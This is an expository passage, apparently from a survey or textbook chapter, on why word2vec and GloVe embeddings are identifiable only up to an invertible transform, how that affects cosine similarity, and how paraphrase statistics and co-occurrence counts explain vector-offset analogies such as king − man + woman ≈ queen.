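The training objectives of word2vec and GloVe contain the vectors only through products of a target vector with a context vector. Take any invertible d × d matrix M, and replace W by MᵀW and C by M⁻¹C. Each product stays the same:

(Mᵀw_i) · (M⁻¹c_j) = w_iᵀ M M⁻¹ c_j = w_i · c_j

The new vectors fit the text exactly as well as the old ones, but the inner product of two target vectors becomes w_iᵀ M Mᵀ w_j. If the target vectors span the space, these inner products all stay the same only when M Mᵀ is the identity matrix, meaning M is a rotation or reflection.

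Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, counted the degrees of freedom this leaves. M has d² in total. Rotations account for d(d − 1)/2 of them and uniform scaling for one, and neither changes cosines. The remaining d(d + 1)/2 − 1 do change cosines, and for d = 300 there are 45,149 of them.

In the four-word example, let M stretch the target vectors by a factor of 3 along the first axis and shrink the context vectors by the same factor along that axis. "King" moves to (3, 1), "queen" to (−3, 1), "man" to (3, −1) and "woman" to (−3, −1). A context vector at (1, 1) moves to (1/3, 1), and its inner product with "king" is still 2.

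| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of king and queen | 0 | −0.8 |
| Cosine of king and man | 0 | 0.8 |
| king − man | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| queen − woman | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

Before the stretch, "king" was equally similar to "queen" and "man", but now "man" is clearly its nearest neighbour. Stretching the second axis instead would have made "queen" the nearest. The four words still form a parallelogram, since king − man + woman is (−3, 1), the new position of "queen".

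This holds for any M, because Mᵀw_king − Mᵀw_man = Mᵀ(w_king − w_man), so equal offsets remain equal. Linear relation maps also remain linear. If w_y = A w_x + u before the change, the map afterwards has the matrix MᵀA(Mᵀ)⁻¹ and the vector Mᵀu. However, whether the matrix is a rotation can depend on M, because stretching the space can turn a rotation into a map that changes lengths.

Real analogies form only approximate parallelograms, and M affects the size of the error. Suppose two candidate answers miss the ideal point by the same distance, the first along the first axis and the second along the second. If M stretches only the first axis, by a factor of three, the first candidate's error triples and the second candidate is now nearer. Analogy scores can therefore depend on M, even though M preserves exact parallelograms.

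Carrington and colleagues tested how much similarity scores can change when the word vectors are transformed. They took published 300-dimensional vectors and computed the rank correlation between their cosines and human ratings. They then transformed the vectors so that no axis dominated. After this step, the 300 coordinates, each treated as a list of values over all words, were at right angles and had equal sums of squares. In another version, they searched for the 300 stretching factors that gave the highest correlation.

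| Test | Vectors | Original | Equalised axes | Best stretch found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim353 | GloVe | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.679 |
| WordSim353 | word2vec | 0.700 | 0.645 | 0.797 |
| SimLex-999 | GloVe | 0.371 | 0.402 | 0.560 |
| SimLex-999 | word2vec | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.583 |

The last column exaggerates what stretching can achieve, because the search tuned 300 factors on the same ratings used for the test, which cover 353 or 999 word pairs. Equalising the axes uses no ratings, but it still changed the scores by 0.03 to 0.06, raising three and lowering one. Differences of this size between two embedding methods may therefore reflect the choice of M rather than what the methods learned about words.

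### What fixes M in practice

In the sign-flipped solution from the previous section, each coordinate has the same sum of squares over all target vectors as over all context vectors. Stretching a target axis by 3 and shrinking the matching context axis by 3 multiplies the target sum by 9 and divides the context sum by 9, so the two no longer match. If the sums of products of different coordinates must also match, the only changes still allowed are rotations and reflections. Allen and colleagues note that when a table allows W and C to be equal, that solution is also unique up to rotation and the order of the coordinates.

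A penalty on the squared lengths of all the vectors has the same effect. If the target and context sums of squares for an axis are both 1, a stretch by 3 raises their total from 2 to 9 + 1/9, or about 9.1. In *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*, Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025) point out that this penalty still permits rotations. They prove that fixing d linearly independent context vectors in advance removes all the freedom, so individual coordinates can be compared between runs. But these vectors can be fixed at any values, so uniqueness alone does not make the cosines meaningful.

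Word2vec has no length penalty, but gradual training from small initial values also tends to produce balance. Each update adds a small multiple g of c_j to w_i and the same multiple of w_i to c_j. If w_i has coordinate a on some axis and c_j has coordinate b, then a² and b² both change by about 2gab. The sum of squared coordinates on that axis therefore changes by about the same amount for the target vectors as for the context vectors. Both sums start near zero, so they remain nearly equal. The same argument applies to products of two different coordinates. Karkada and colleagues' formula for the learned vectors has this balance because it scales the eigenvectors in the same way as the sign-flipped solution.

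The balance is only approximate with steps of finite size, and methods that adapt the step size separately for each coordinate, as GloVe's does, can disturb it. GloVe also usually outputs the sum of each word's two vectors, which Carrington and colleagues note is not generally optimal for its own objective. In practice, the cosines between word2vec's target vectors therefore depend on how training proceeds as well as on the text, but they are not arbitrary.

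### The dispute over cosine similarity

The same problem arises in recommender systems, which predict a user's choices from inner products of user vectors and item vectors. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, analysed two versions of such a model. In one, the training penalty depends only on the product of the model's two matrices, so stretching any axis leaves the fit unchanged. When the model has as many dimensions as items, one such stretch makes the cosine between every two different items zero. They also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five groups. Three stretches of the same 50-dimensional solution gave very different similarities between items.

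In the other version, separate penalties on the two matrices remove this freedom. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting cosines are the best measure of similarity. They suggest, as one remedy, multiplying the two matrices back together and comparing items in the original space. For two words, this means listing each target vector's inner products with all the context vectors and comparing the lists. The choice of M does not affect these lists, so a similarity computed from them depends only on what the training objective determines.

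Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from using cosines after training with unrestricted inner products. He argues that the ambiguity disappears if training keeps every item vector at length one, because any unequal stretch would change the length of at least one vector. The proof has a gap, because lengthening one coordinate can compensate for shortening another. If we scale our four word vectors to length one and then multiply the first coordinate by √1.8 and the second by √0.2, all four still have length one, but the cosine of "king" and "queen" again falls from 0 to −0.8.

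The argument probably still works for a full vocabulary. When d = 300, M Mᵀ has 45,150 independent entries, and 100,000 words in varied directions would impose more than enough conditions to determine them all. However, ordinary word2vec and GloVe do not keep their vectors at length one during training, and Bouhsine agrees that normalising the vectors afterwards does not solve the problem.

### Matching separately trained spaces

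If the pattern of inner products carries meaning, embeddings trained on different texts should have similar patterns even though their coordinates are unrelated. Translation provides a test. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews methods that train separate embeddings for two languages and then look for a rotation that aligns one set of vectors with the other. Lample and colleagues did this without a dictionary. For pairs such as English and Italian, their word-for-word translations were as good as or better than those from methods trained on known translations. Artetxe and colleagues' method also worked for English and Finnish, which are much less alike.

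Rotations preserve inner products, so these results are stronger evidence than a fit by an arbitrary matrix would be. Ramidi and Scharp warn that skip-gram training may impose a particular geometry on the vectors, which would make separate spaces look alike. A shared training method could explain why the spaces have a similar overall shape, but not why individual words land near their translations.

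The pattern of inner products can also link words to images. In a study by Aho and colleagues that Ramidi and Scharp describe, a simulated learner had separate embeddings of words and images and knew some of the links between them. It then matched two new words with two new images by choosing the pairing that made their similarities to known concepts agree best. It was right roughly 80% of the time with about 21 known concepts and about 90% of the time with 83, compared with 50% for guessing.

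Another way to compare two spaces is to describe each word by its cosines with a fixed list of anchor words. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, applied this to word2vec and FastText, a related method that also uses the character sequences within words. They took about 20,000 words found in both sets of vectors and drew 300 anchors at random. The average cosine between a word's vectors in the two spaces was 0.01 for the original vectors and 0.86 for the lists of anchor similarities.

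That figure is hard to judge without a baseline, since lists of mostly positive cosines may resemble each other anyway. The ranking of the matches is more informative. Moschella and colleagues searched one space for the list most similar to a word's list in the other, and usually found the same word. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other, where 1 would mean the same word always ranked first. An arbitrary M can change the cosines with anchors, so this agreement also suggests that training produces a similar M in both programs.

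Using anchors changes the similarities within each space. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) reports that the cosines between words before and after the conversion had a correlation of 0.79 for FastText and 0.78 for word2vec. Information need not have been lost, because a word's list of cosines determines its direction if the anchors span the space. But if the word vectors w_i and w_j have length one, and the columns of a matrix A are the anchors scaled to length one, the inner product of the two words' lists is w_iᵀ A Aᵀ w_j. This has the same form as the effect of M, so describing words by anchors stretches the space in the directions where many anchors lie.

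### Where the patterns disagree

The spaces agree only partly. Moschella and colleagues also compared each word's ten nearest neighbours in the two spaces after conversion to anchor similarities. The number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct words across both lists averaged 0.34 in one direction and 0.39 in the other, which corresponds to only five or six shared neighbours out of ten. The broad arrangement of the vocabulary is therefore more stable than a word's nearest neighbours.

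The pattern depends on the method used to compute the vectors, even when the text is the same. *The Linguistic Structure of Dependency-Conditioned Embeddings* (Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, 2026) uses 103 million words of Wikipedia to compute a separate vector for each word in each grammatical role. It compares two versions based on positive PMI with two based on skip-gram. For each of 50 roles, it ranks the pairwise cosines of 200 words in each version and correlates the rankings between versions. The average correlation was 0.77 to 0.79 between versions of the same type, but only 0.58 to 0.65 between a PMI version and a skip-gram version.

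The agreement between the two types ranged from 0.91 to −0.03, depending on the role. It was highest for words joined to others by a conjunction, like "cats" in "cats and dogs", and lowest for nouns described only by determiners such as "the" and "a". Determiners reveal little about what a noun means, which may explain the low agreement. Different methods seem to recover more of the same pattern when the text provides more information about a word.

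Inner products also reflect how often a word occurs, partly through the lengths of the vectors. The PMI values of a word like "the" are mostly close to zero, so its vector can be short if the embedding fits plain PMI. A rare word can also have a short vector, because training starts with small values and updates them only a few times. A vector's length therefore depends on both how specific the word's associations are and how much data there is about it.

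Cosine similarity removes the effect of vector length, but word frequency can also influence direction, as Mimno and Thompson found with GloVe. Steck and colleagues recommend correcting for the popularity of items before or during training, because normalising afterwards can give poorer similarities. The inner products therefore reflect the corpus and the training procedure as well as meaning.

### Does the pattern fix what words refer to?

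Even if every method produced the same pattern, one could object that inner products relate words only to other words, so they do not by themselves connect "cat" to cats. Ramidi and Scharp trace this philosophical objection to the "symbol grounding problem", the problem of how symbols get their meaning, which Stevan Harnad formulated in 1990. Harnad answered that they get it through perception.

In a newer version by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an intelligent octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns the statistics of the messages well enough to imitate the islanders convincingly. Then an islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot understand the instructions because it has no experience of coconuts or catapults.

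The best reply, which Ramidi and Scharp take from Anders Søgaard, is that the pattern among words depends on the world. People use "mountain", "trail" and "camping" together because they encounter the corresponding things together. If images contain a similar pattern, one can match the two patterns to work out which word goes with which kind of object. Ramidi and Scharp cite results in which a linear map from text vectors to image vectors, fitted on a few known pairs, also worked for new concepts. Schnaus and colleagues used no known pairs and correctly classified 51.1% of the images in a ten-category test, compared with 10% for guessing.

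These results show that the pattern can greatly narrow down what words refer to, but they all rely on a second source of information about the world. In Ramidi and Scharp's version of the story, the octopus learns what a coconut is after it gets a camera, so the pattern among words is not enough on its own. They add that the words were already connected to the world through the people who wrote the text, whose experiences shaped which words occur together. This plausibly explains where reference comes from, but it places the source in the history of the words, which the inner products only reflect. A word can also have a stable place in the pattern without referring to anything. For example, "dragon" is close to the words for serpents and monsters in both English and Portuguese.

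## How adding and subtracting vectors expresses paraphrase and analogy

The theory's second claim is that a relation such as "man is to king" corresponds to a transformation from one vector to another. Allen and Hospedales derive the simplest case, adding an offset, from the statistics of text. They work mostly with PMI vectors, which have one entry per vocabulary word, and extend the result to word2vec's much shorter vectors at the end. Their central idea is that adding the vectors of "man" and "royal" gives roughly the vector of "king", because the words that appear around "king" are much the same as those that appear around "man" and "royal" when these two occur together.

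### PMI vectors and their surface

The definition of PMI simplifies if we divide the top and bottom of the fraction by p(i):

PMI(i, j) = log [ p(j|i) / p(j) ]

Here p(j|i) is again the probability of finding j near i, and p(j) is the overall probability of j as a context word. The PMI vector for i therefore lists how much the presence of i changes the log probability of each context word j. A word that changed none of these probabilities would have a vector of zeros.

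The entries cannot vary freely, because the probabilities of a word's neighbours must add up to one. If a word's PMI vector has the entries s_j, then the probability of finding j near it is p(j) multiplied by e^(s_j), so

Σ p(j) e^(s_j) = 1

where the sum runs over all context words j. Every PMI vector lies on the surface that this equation describes, which Allen and colleagues call the PMI surface. It has one dimension fewer than the space around it, and the exponentials make it curved.

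Suppose a language has only two context words, each making up half of the text. If the first appears near a target word 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, the target word's PMI vector is (log 1.6, log 0.4), or (0.47, −0.92). A word with the opposite percentages has the vector (−0.92, 0.47). Their sum is (−0.45, −0.45), which cannot be the PMI vector of any word, because the two context words cannot both be rarer than usual near the same word.

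The sum of two PMI vectors therefore usually lies off the surface. For words i and i′, it lies on the surface only if the terms p(j|i)p(j|i′)/p(j) add up to one. Because the sum of two PMI vectors is not always another PMI vector, adding word vectors needs a justification from probability.

### Subtraction and KL divergence

Subtracting one PMI vector from another removes p(j), as in the comparison of "ice" and "steam", and leaves the logarithm of p(j|i)/p(j|i′) for each context word j. If we average these logarithms over the neighbours of i, we get the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

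D(i‖i′) = Σ p(j|i) log [ p(j|i) / p(j|i′) ]

The divergence is zero if the two words have the same neighbour distribution, and positive otherwise. It should be small for near-synonyms. In the language with two context words, the divergence between the word with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and a word with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.8 × 0.47 + 0.2 × (−0.92), or about 0.19. Averaging over the neighbours of the other word, with the signs reversed, gives 0.22, so the result depends on which word's probabilities are used as weights.

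The KL divergence is the inner product of the vector of i's neighbour probabilities and the difference of the two PMI vectors. Allen and colleagues also interpret it geometrically. The vector of i's neighbour probabilities is perpendicular to the surface at i's point, so the divergence is proportional to the distance between the other word's point and the surface's tangent plane at i.

Straight-line distance between PMI vectors does not use these weights, so a difference at a rare context word counts as much as the same difference at a common one. Allen and colleagues find no obvious meaning in the straight-line distance between embeddings.

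### What counts as a paraphrase

In everyday terms, a word paraphrases a set of words if it could take their place in the text. Allen and Hospedales build on a definition by Gittens and colleagues (2017), which compares the words found around each. Let p(c|man, royal) be the probability of finding the context word c near "man" and "royal" when both appear in the same window. The paraphrase error of "king" for this pair is

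ρ(c) = log [ p(c|king) / p(c|man, royal) ]

"King" paraphrases {man, royal} if ρ(c) is small for every word c in the vocabulary. This can hold even if the pair is much rarer than "king", because the definition compares only which words appear around each and in what proportions.

One could instead choose the word with the lowest KL divergence from the pair. Allen and Hospedales show that, with enough text, this word best explains the neighbours observed around the pair. The direction of the divergence also affects which word is chosen. Weighting by the pair's neighbours favours a word that covers all the pair's contexts, even if it has other uses, whereas weighting by the candidate word's neighbours favours one with no uses beyond those of the pair.

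However, even the best available word may be a poor match. Minimizing the divergence also places only one condition on the word's vector, and many vectors satisfy it, so it can't explain why the vector of "king" should lie near one particular sum. Requiring a small error for every context word gives one condition for each entry of the PMI vector.

### The error terms

Allen and Hospedales prove an equation, their Lemma 1, that connects paraphrase with addition. For "king" and the pair {man, royal}, it is

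PMI(king, c) = PMI(man, c) + PMI(royal, c) + ρ(c) + σ(c) − τ

with two further terms:

σ(c) = log [ p(man, royal|c) / (p(man|c) p(royal|c)) ]

τ = log [ p(man, royal) / (p(man) p(royal)) ]

In these formulas, p(man|c) is the probability that "man" appears in the window around c, and p(man, royal|c) is the probability that both words do. The number τ measures how much more often the two words share a window than if they were independent. The term σ(c) measures the same thing within the windows around c, so it has a separate value for each context word. Allen and Hospedales call σ and τ together the dependence error. It depends only on the relationship between "man" and "royal", so it is the same for any candidate paraphrase.

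The proof treats the pair as if it were a single word with its own PMI:

PMI({man, royal}, c) = log [ p(man, royal|c) / p(man, royal) ]

If "man" and "royal" were independent, both overall and in the windows around c, each joint probability would be the product of two separate probabilities, and the PMI of the pair would be PMI(man, c) + PMI(royal, c). In general, σ(c) corrects the numerator and τ corrects the denominator, so the PMI of the pair is this sum plus σ(c) − τ. Replacing the pair with "king" changes the PMI by ρ(c), by definition. The equation is exact for any word and any pair, as long as none of the probabilities is zero, and it extends to larger sets.

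Geometrically, the dependence error is the vector from the sum of the two vectors, which is usually off the PMI surface, to the point on the surface that represents the pair. The paraphrase error is the vector from that point to the point for "king", which is also on the surface.

### The context word "crown"

The following invented numbers illustrate one entry of these vectors, the one for the context word "crown".

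| | Probability in all windows | Probability in windows around "crown" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 |
| royal | 0.002 | 0.1 | 50 |
| both | 0.00004 | 0.004 | 100 |

The PMI of "man" with "crown" is log 2 and that of "royal" with "crown" is log 50, which add up to log 100. If "man" and "royal" occurred independently, they would appear together in 0.00002 of all windows and 0.002 of the windows around "crown". They actually appear together twice as often in both cases, so σ and τ are both log 2 and cancel. The PMI of the pair with "crown" is therefore also log 100.

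Suppose the PMI of "king" with "crown" is log 80, or 4.38. The paraphrase error is then log 0.8, or −0.22, which means "crown" is 20% less likely near "king" than near "man" and "royal" together. This error is fairly small compared with the PMI.

Suppose instead that "man" and "royal" appear together in only 0.002 of the windows around "crown". Then σ is zero, the PMI of the pair is log 50, and the paraphrase error is log 1.6. The total of the three terms is still log 0.8, because the PMI values of the three single words have not changed. The joint probability affects only how the total divides into paraphrase error and dependence error.

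In practice, dependence errors often do not cancel. In *When the Whole Is Less Than the Sum of Its Parts*, Paperno and Baroni studied how the PMI values of a phrase relate to those of its words. According to Allen's thesis, they found that the correction corresponding to σ − τ was negative in 92% of their adjective–noun examples, so adding the two words' PMI values usually overestimated the phrase's association with a context word.

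In word2vec, the log k shift causes a further error. It lowers each target–context inner product by log k, so it lowers the sum of two words' products by 2 log k but the product for "king" by only log k. With k = 5, the sum for the context word "crown" becomes log 4 and the product for "king" becomes log 16, so the gap between them is log 4 instead of log 0.8. The shift adds the same log 5 to the gap for every context word, so word2vec's vectors should express paraphrases less accurately than vectors fitted to plain PMI.

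### From paraphrase to word transformation

The paraphrase of {man, royal} by "king" can also describe a change from "man" to "king". Adding "royal" to "man" narrows the contexts to those in which both words occur, and these resemble the contexts of "king". Allen and Hospedales call this a word transformation.

A single added word often describes the difference between two words poorly. In *explaining analogies explained*, Allen (2019) notes that "royal" or "crown" accounts only crudely for the difference between "man" and "king", and that the difference between "woman" and "queen" accounts for it better. Using such differences requires subtracting words as well as adding them. Allen compares this with arithmetic, where we can make 5 and 8 equal by adding 3 to the 5 or subtracting 3 from the 8. Similarly, subtracting a word from one side of a paraphrase means adding it to the other.

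The definition therefore needs paraphrases between two sets of words, which hold when nearly the same distribution of neighbours surrounds each set. A transformation takes x to y by adding the words S⁺ and subtracting the words S⁻ if

{x} ∪ S⁺ paraphrases {y} ∪ S⁻

For example, adding "queen" and subtracting "woman" turns "man" into "king" if {man, queen} paraphrases {king, woman}. Roughly the same words should then appear around "man" and "queen" when they occur together as around "king" and "woman" when they occur together. Neither pair names a single concept, and Allen and Hospedales accept that such sets may have no intuitive meaning.

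### Analogies as shared transformations

Allen and Hospedales define an analogy as two word transformations that add and subtract the same words. "Man is to king as woman is to queen" is true under this definition if some added words S⁺ and subtracted words S⁻ transform both "man" into "king" and "woman" into "queen". "Is to" stands for a transformation, and "as" means that the two transformations are the same.

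The parallelogram follows in two steps. Let D be the sum of the PMI vectors of the added words minus the sum of those of the subtracted words. Applying the equation for error terms to both sides of each paraphrase gives

PMI_king − PMI_man = D + e₁

PMI_queen − PMI_woman = D + e₂

where PMI_king is the whole PMI vector of "king", and e₁ and e₂ contain the paraphrase and dependence errors. Since D is the same in both lines, the two offsets differ only by the errors. If more pairs share the same S⁺ and S⁻, they all have D as their approximate offset, which is the strong form of the claim about relations.

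It remains to find suitable words for S⁺ and S⁻. Adding "king" and subtracting "man" takes "man" to "king" with no paraphrase error, because the set on each side is then {man, king}. Allen and Hospedales show that if an analogy holds, the words that transform one pair also transform the other, apart from dependence errors. Adding "king" and subtracting "man" should therefore take "woman" to "queen" as well, so {woman, king} should paraphrase {man, queen}. With these sets, the result is

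PMI_queen = PMI_king − PMI_man + PMI_woman + ρ + (σ_wk − σ_mq) − (τ_wk − τ_mq)

where wk stands for {woman, king} and mq for {man, queen}. The entry of ρ for a context word c is log [p(c|man, queen)/p(c|woman, king)], which must be small if the analogy holds. The σ and τ terms measure the dependence within each pair, as before, and each τ is subtracted from every entry.

If a linear function turns PMI vectors into embeddings, it preserves their sums and differences. The embedding of "queen" then equals king − man + woman plus the same function applied to the error terms. Allen and Hospedales calculated these terms from text8, a small Wikipedia sample. Among the words they plotted, "queen" had the smallest total error. Related words such as "prince" and "lord" lay fairly close to the ideal point, and unrelated words lay further away.

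### Why errors cancel more easily in analogies

In a one-word paraphrase, σ has its own value for each context word, while τ is a single number. They cancel for every context word only if σ is the same for all of them, and there is no reason to expect this across a vocabulary of 100,000 words. In an analogy, the σ of one pair offsets the σ of the other, and likewise for τ, so the errors cancel if the two pairs have similar dependence, even if neither pair is close to independent.

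Suppose that "woman" and "king" share a window four times as often as they would if they were independent, and that this factor falls to three in windows around "crown". The dependence error for this pair is log 3 − log 4, or −0.29. If the factors for "man" and "queen" are 2.5 overall and 2 around "crown", their error is log 2 − log 2.5, or −0.22. The analogy depends only on the difference between the two errors, which is −0.06 before rounding each error.

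Allen and Hospedales support this point with the trivial analogy "man is to king as man is to king". The words "man" and "king" are not independent, but the analogy's total error is zero, so the dependence terms must cancel. This shows that cancellation is possible, but only when the two pairs are identical. Measurements are needed to determine whether the terms also cancel in useful analogies.

The log k shift, which distorts one-word paraphrases, cancels in analogies because {woman, king} and {man, queen} contain the same number of words.

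The total error is rarely exactly zero. Allen argues in his thesis that real embeddings are unlikely to form exact parallelograms, because that would require strong independence conditions. On this view, the gap at the corner results from the statistics of language, and its size should vary from one analogy to another.

Allen and colleagues also use the error terms to explain why an analogy can be easier to solve in one direction than in the other. They suggest that the missing word may depend less on its partner in one direction, and that some words lie in crowded regions with many wrong answers nearby. The first suggestion is hard to accept for the correct answer. Whether we look for "queen" or for "woman", the total error is the same vector with the opposite sign, so the correct answer misses the ideal point by the same distance. A difference in accuracy must therefore come from the competing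 words, which fits the second suggestion, or from the way the test measures closeness.

### How much the definition assumes

Allen and Hospedales point out that any word can be transformed into any other by adding and subtracting words. For example, adding "carburettor" and subtracting "man" takes "man" to "carburettor", because the starting word plus the added word and the target word plus the subtracted word are the same set, {man, carburettor}. The existence of a transformation from "man" to "king" therefore doesn't show how the two words are related. A transformation is informative only if the same added and subtracted words also connect a second pair.

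Even with that requirement, the definition picks out genuine analogies only if the dependence errors are small or cancel. Suppose that "piston", "gasket" and "carburettor" together determine their surroundings so completely that a further word makes no difference. Adding and subtracting these same three words would then take "man" to "king", and any other word to any other, so every set of four words would count as an analogy. The theorem would still be correct, but the dependence errors would be so large that no parallelogram would follow.

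For the same reason, Allen's 2019 claim that an analogy holds if and only if {woman, king} paraphrases {man, queen} needs a qualification. The paraphrase implies the analogy, because adding "king" and subtracting "man" transforms "man" into "king" and "woman" into "queen". But the analogy implies the paraphrase only up to dependence error, as stated in the original proof.

A more basic objection is that the definition comes close to assuming the result. In effect, it requires {woman, king} and {man, queen} to have nearly the same neighbours. Taking logarithms and separating each pair into its two words then gives the parallelogram plus error terms. Readers may feel that the theory only replaces the question of why human analogies produce parallelograms with the question of why the two pairs should have the same neighbours.

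Allen's reply in his thesis is somewhat persuasive. The equations are identities that hold for any words, and analogies that satisfy the statistical conditions more closely have smaller errors. The theory therefore accounts for both parallelograms and departures from them. The definition is also somewhat appealing in its own right because it gives "is to" and "as" separate meanings. And the theorem connects two different things, since a paraphrase concerns words that occur together, while word2vec learns a separate vector for each word.

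The theorem cannot show that what people call an analogy satisfies the definition. Allen concedes that it explains only the analogies that do, and that others may not. For example, a kitten is both the young of a cat and smaller than a cat. These are different relations, but the vectors of "kitten" and "cat" have only one offset between them. Relations that lack a common context shift need other kinds of relation map.

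### Whether word2vec is linear enough

The proof establishes parallelograms among PMI vectors. To extend it to embeddings, Allen and Hospedales assume that mapping PMI vectors to embeddings approximately preserves addition. A least-squares mapping preserves it exactly, but word2vec's loss is non-linear, and they leave a proof for word2vec outside the scope of their work. They justify the assumption partly by observing that word2vec's vectors behave linearly, which is part of what the theory should explain. For GloVe, they only conjecture that the same reasoning applies, perhaps more weakly, because GloVe's adjustable constants allow a wider range of solutions.

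Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, tested the assumption on text8. They trained 500-dimensional word2vec vectors with settings close to those in the theory. They used one fake pair per real pair, drew the fakes in proportion to plain word frequency, and did not discard frequent words. For each of the 10,000 most frequent words, they compared its actual vector with a linear projection of its PMI vector. The average correlation was 0.64, and most values lay between 0.5 and 0.8. "King" had one of the highest, at 0.825.

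A correlation of 0.64 means the linear prediction accounts for about 41% of the variation in a typical vector's coordinates. Part of the mismatch may arise because Fournier and Dunbar replaced infinite entries in the PMI table with zeros. They conclude that the relationship may be linear enough for the theory, although it is far from exact.

The linearity assumption also matters less for where the pattern comes from than for how well word2vec preserves it. The theorem applies directly to the rows of the PMI table because they need no projection. Levy and Goldberg's long vectors, which came from a version of the table without negative values, scored about as well as word2vec on the large mixed set of analogies, which supports the idea that the pattern already exists in the PMI values.

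### Parallelograms without paraphrases

The theorem does not work in reverse, because vectors can add up correctly without a paraphrase. Allen and Hospedales describe two ways this can happen. The errors may be large but cancel one another, or they may lie in directions that the embedding discards. The two consider cancellation highly unlikely, because it would have to happen for all context words at once. But with 100,000 words and 300 dimensions, a linear projection discards 99,700 directions, so many errors would not show up in the embedding.

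That argument would be sound if the errors were unrelated, but the joint probability of the two words enters ρ and σ with opposite signs. In the "crown" example, halving the joint probability raised ρ by log 2 and lowered σ by log 2. A pair of words with a special combined meaning could produce such a cancellation throughout the vocabulary. For example, "mustard" and "bun" might appear near "hot" and "dog" when the two occur together, while the sum of the PMI vectors of "hot" and "dog" might be close to the vector of "panting". "Panting" would then be a poor paraphrase of the pair, and its large paraphrase error would offset a large dependence error.

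Fournier and Dunbar examined whether the required paraphrases exist in real text. They searched the text8 corpus for word pairs, such as "king" and "woman", from the analogies in BATS, a test set covering many kinds of relation. Only 16% of the pairs appeared in the same five-word window. For the rest, the error terms are undefined. Yet word2vec vectors trained on the same text with the same window size achieved the expected accuracy on BATS.

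Allen and Hospedales had anticipated missing counts. They assume a corpus and window large enough that every probability they need is above zero, and they note that a window can be very wide if distant words receive less weight. Allen adds in his thesis that the error terms are hard to calculate because they depend on counts of three words occurring together, which are sparse and unreliable. His point about measurement is fair, but the vectors that solved the analogies came from the small corpus with the narrow window.

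For the pairs that did occur together, Fournier and Dunbar averaged the lengths of the error vectors within each of 30 relations. The average paraphrase error ranged from 97 to 432. The average dependence error left after the two pairs offset each other ranged from 514 to 1,302 and was larger than the paraphrase error in every relation, so the expected cancellation was far from complete in these data.

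But these lengths are hard to interpret. Fournier and Dunbar replaced zeros with a tiny number to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, which gives each of those entries a size of about 34.5. About 680 such entries, out of 71,290 context words, would produce a length of 900. Fournier and Dunbar say the exact choice of the tiny number does not matter within reason, but missing counts may still account for much of the measured error.

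For an analogy such as man, king, woman and queen, the main test ranked about 100 million word pairs by how closely they matched {woman, king}. If a small paraphrase error explained why the analogy works, {man, queen} should rank near the top. For most relations, the average rank of the correct pair was between 1 million and 20 million. A rank of 8 million out of 100 million is better than expected by chance, but the analogy test usually requires the correct word to come first. The correct pair still ranked poorly when the ranking included only pairs that shared at least one word with it.

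The ranking measures the paraphrase error only approximately. Fournier and Dunbar compared the logarithms of p(man, queen|c) and p(woman, king|c), the probabilities of finding each pair around a context word c. Subtracting one logarithm from the other gives ρ(c) only up to a constant that depends on how common the two pairs are overall. The test therefore penalises pairs that differ in frequency, although the definition of paraphrase allows this. The penalty may worsen the ranks, but removing it would not help with the 84% of pairs that never occur together.

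The algebra suggests why analogies can succeed even when the paraphrases fail. Word2vec learns from counts of two words at a time, so it never uses the probability that "woman" and "king" both appear around "crown". That probability occurs in both ρ and σ_wk and cancels when we add the errors. We could change it without moving any of the four vectors, as long as the pairwise counts stayed the same. The paraphrase account explains what a parallelogram means when the dependence errors are small or offset each other, but the pairwise counts alone determine how close the PMI vectors come to forming one.

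## Which co-occurrence statistics make an analogy close exactly

Word2vec learns from counts of word pairs, so we should be able to state in terms of those counts when a parallelogram closes. One condition uses only the counts among the analogy's four words, while another compares how often each of the four occurs with every word in the vocabulary.

### Ten inner products

Let each word stand for its target vector, and let the gap be king − man + woman − queen, which is zero when the parallelogram closes. The inner product of the gap with itself is its squared length:

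|gap|² = king·king + man·man + woman·woman + queen·queen
+ 2(king·woman + man·queen)
− 2(king·man + king·queen + man·woman + woman·queen)

The sum contains four squared lengths and six inner products between different words. The two pairs with a plus sign are opposite corners of the parallelogram, and the four pairs with a minus sign are corners joined by a side. The parallelogram closes if and only if the sum is zero. We can call this the Gram condition, because it involves only the Gram matrix of the four words.

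In the earlier two-dimensional example, "man" is (1, −1), "woman" is (−1, −1), "king" is (1, 1) and "queen" is (−1, 1). The squared lengths add up to 8, the two diagonal products are −2 each, and the four side products are zero, so the total is 8 + 2(−4) = 0. If "queen" moves to (−1, 2), the squared lengths add up to 11, the diagonal products to −5 and the side products to 0. The total is 11 + 2(−5) = 1, and the gap is one unit long.

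Now suppose that every word's target and context vectors are equal, and that the inner products match PMI − log k without error. We can then replace each product in the sum with a PMI value. The log k terms cancel, and so do the frequencies of the individual words, which leaves

|gap|² = log [ p(king, king) p(man, man) p(woman, woman) p(queen, queen) ]
+ 2 log [ p(king, woman) p(man, queen) ]
− 2 log [ p(king, man) p(king, queen) p(man, woman) p(woman, queen) ]

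Under these assumptions, ten co-occurrence probabilities determine whether the analogy closes. GloVe gives the same formula, because its per-word constants cancel too. Four of the ten probabilities measure how often a word occurs near itself. If "queen" never occurs near itself, the formula has no finite value.

### A ratio for every context word

The PMI vectors of the four words form a parallelogram when king − queen equals man − woman in every entry. In the entry for a context word x, the overall frequency of x cancels, and the requirement becomes

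p(x|king) / p(x|queen) = p(x|man) / p(x|woman)

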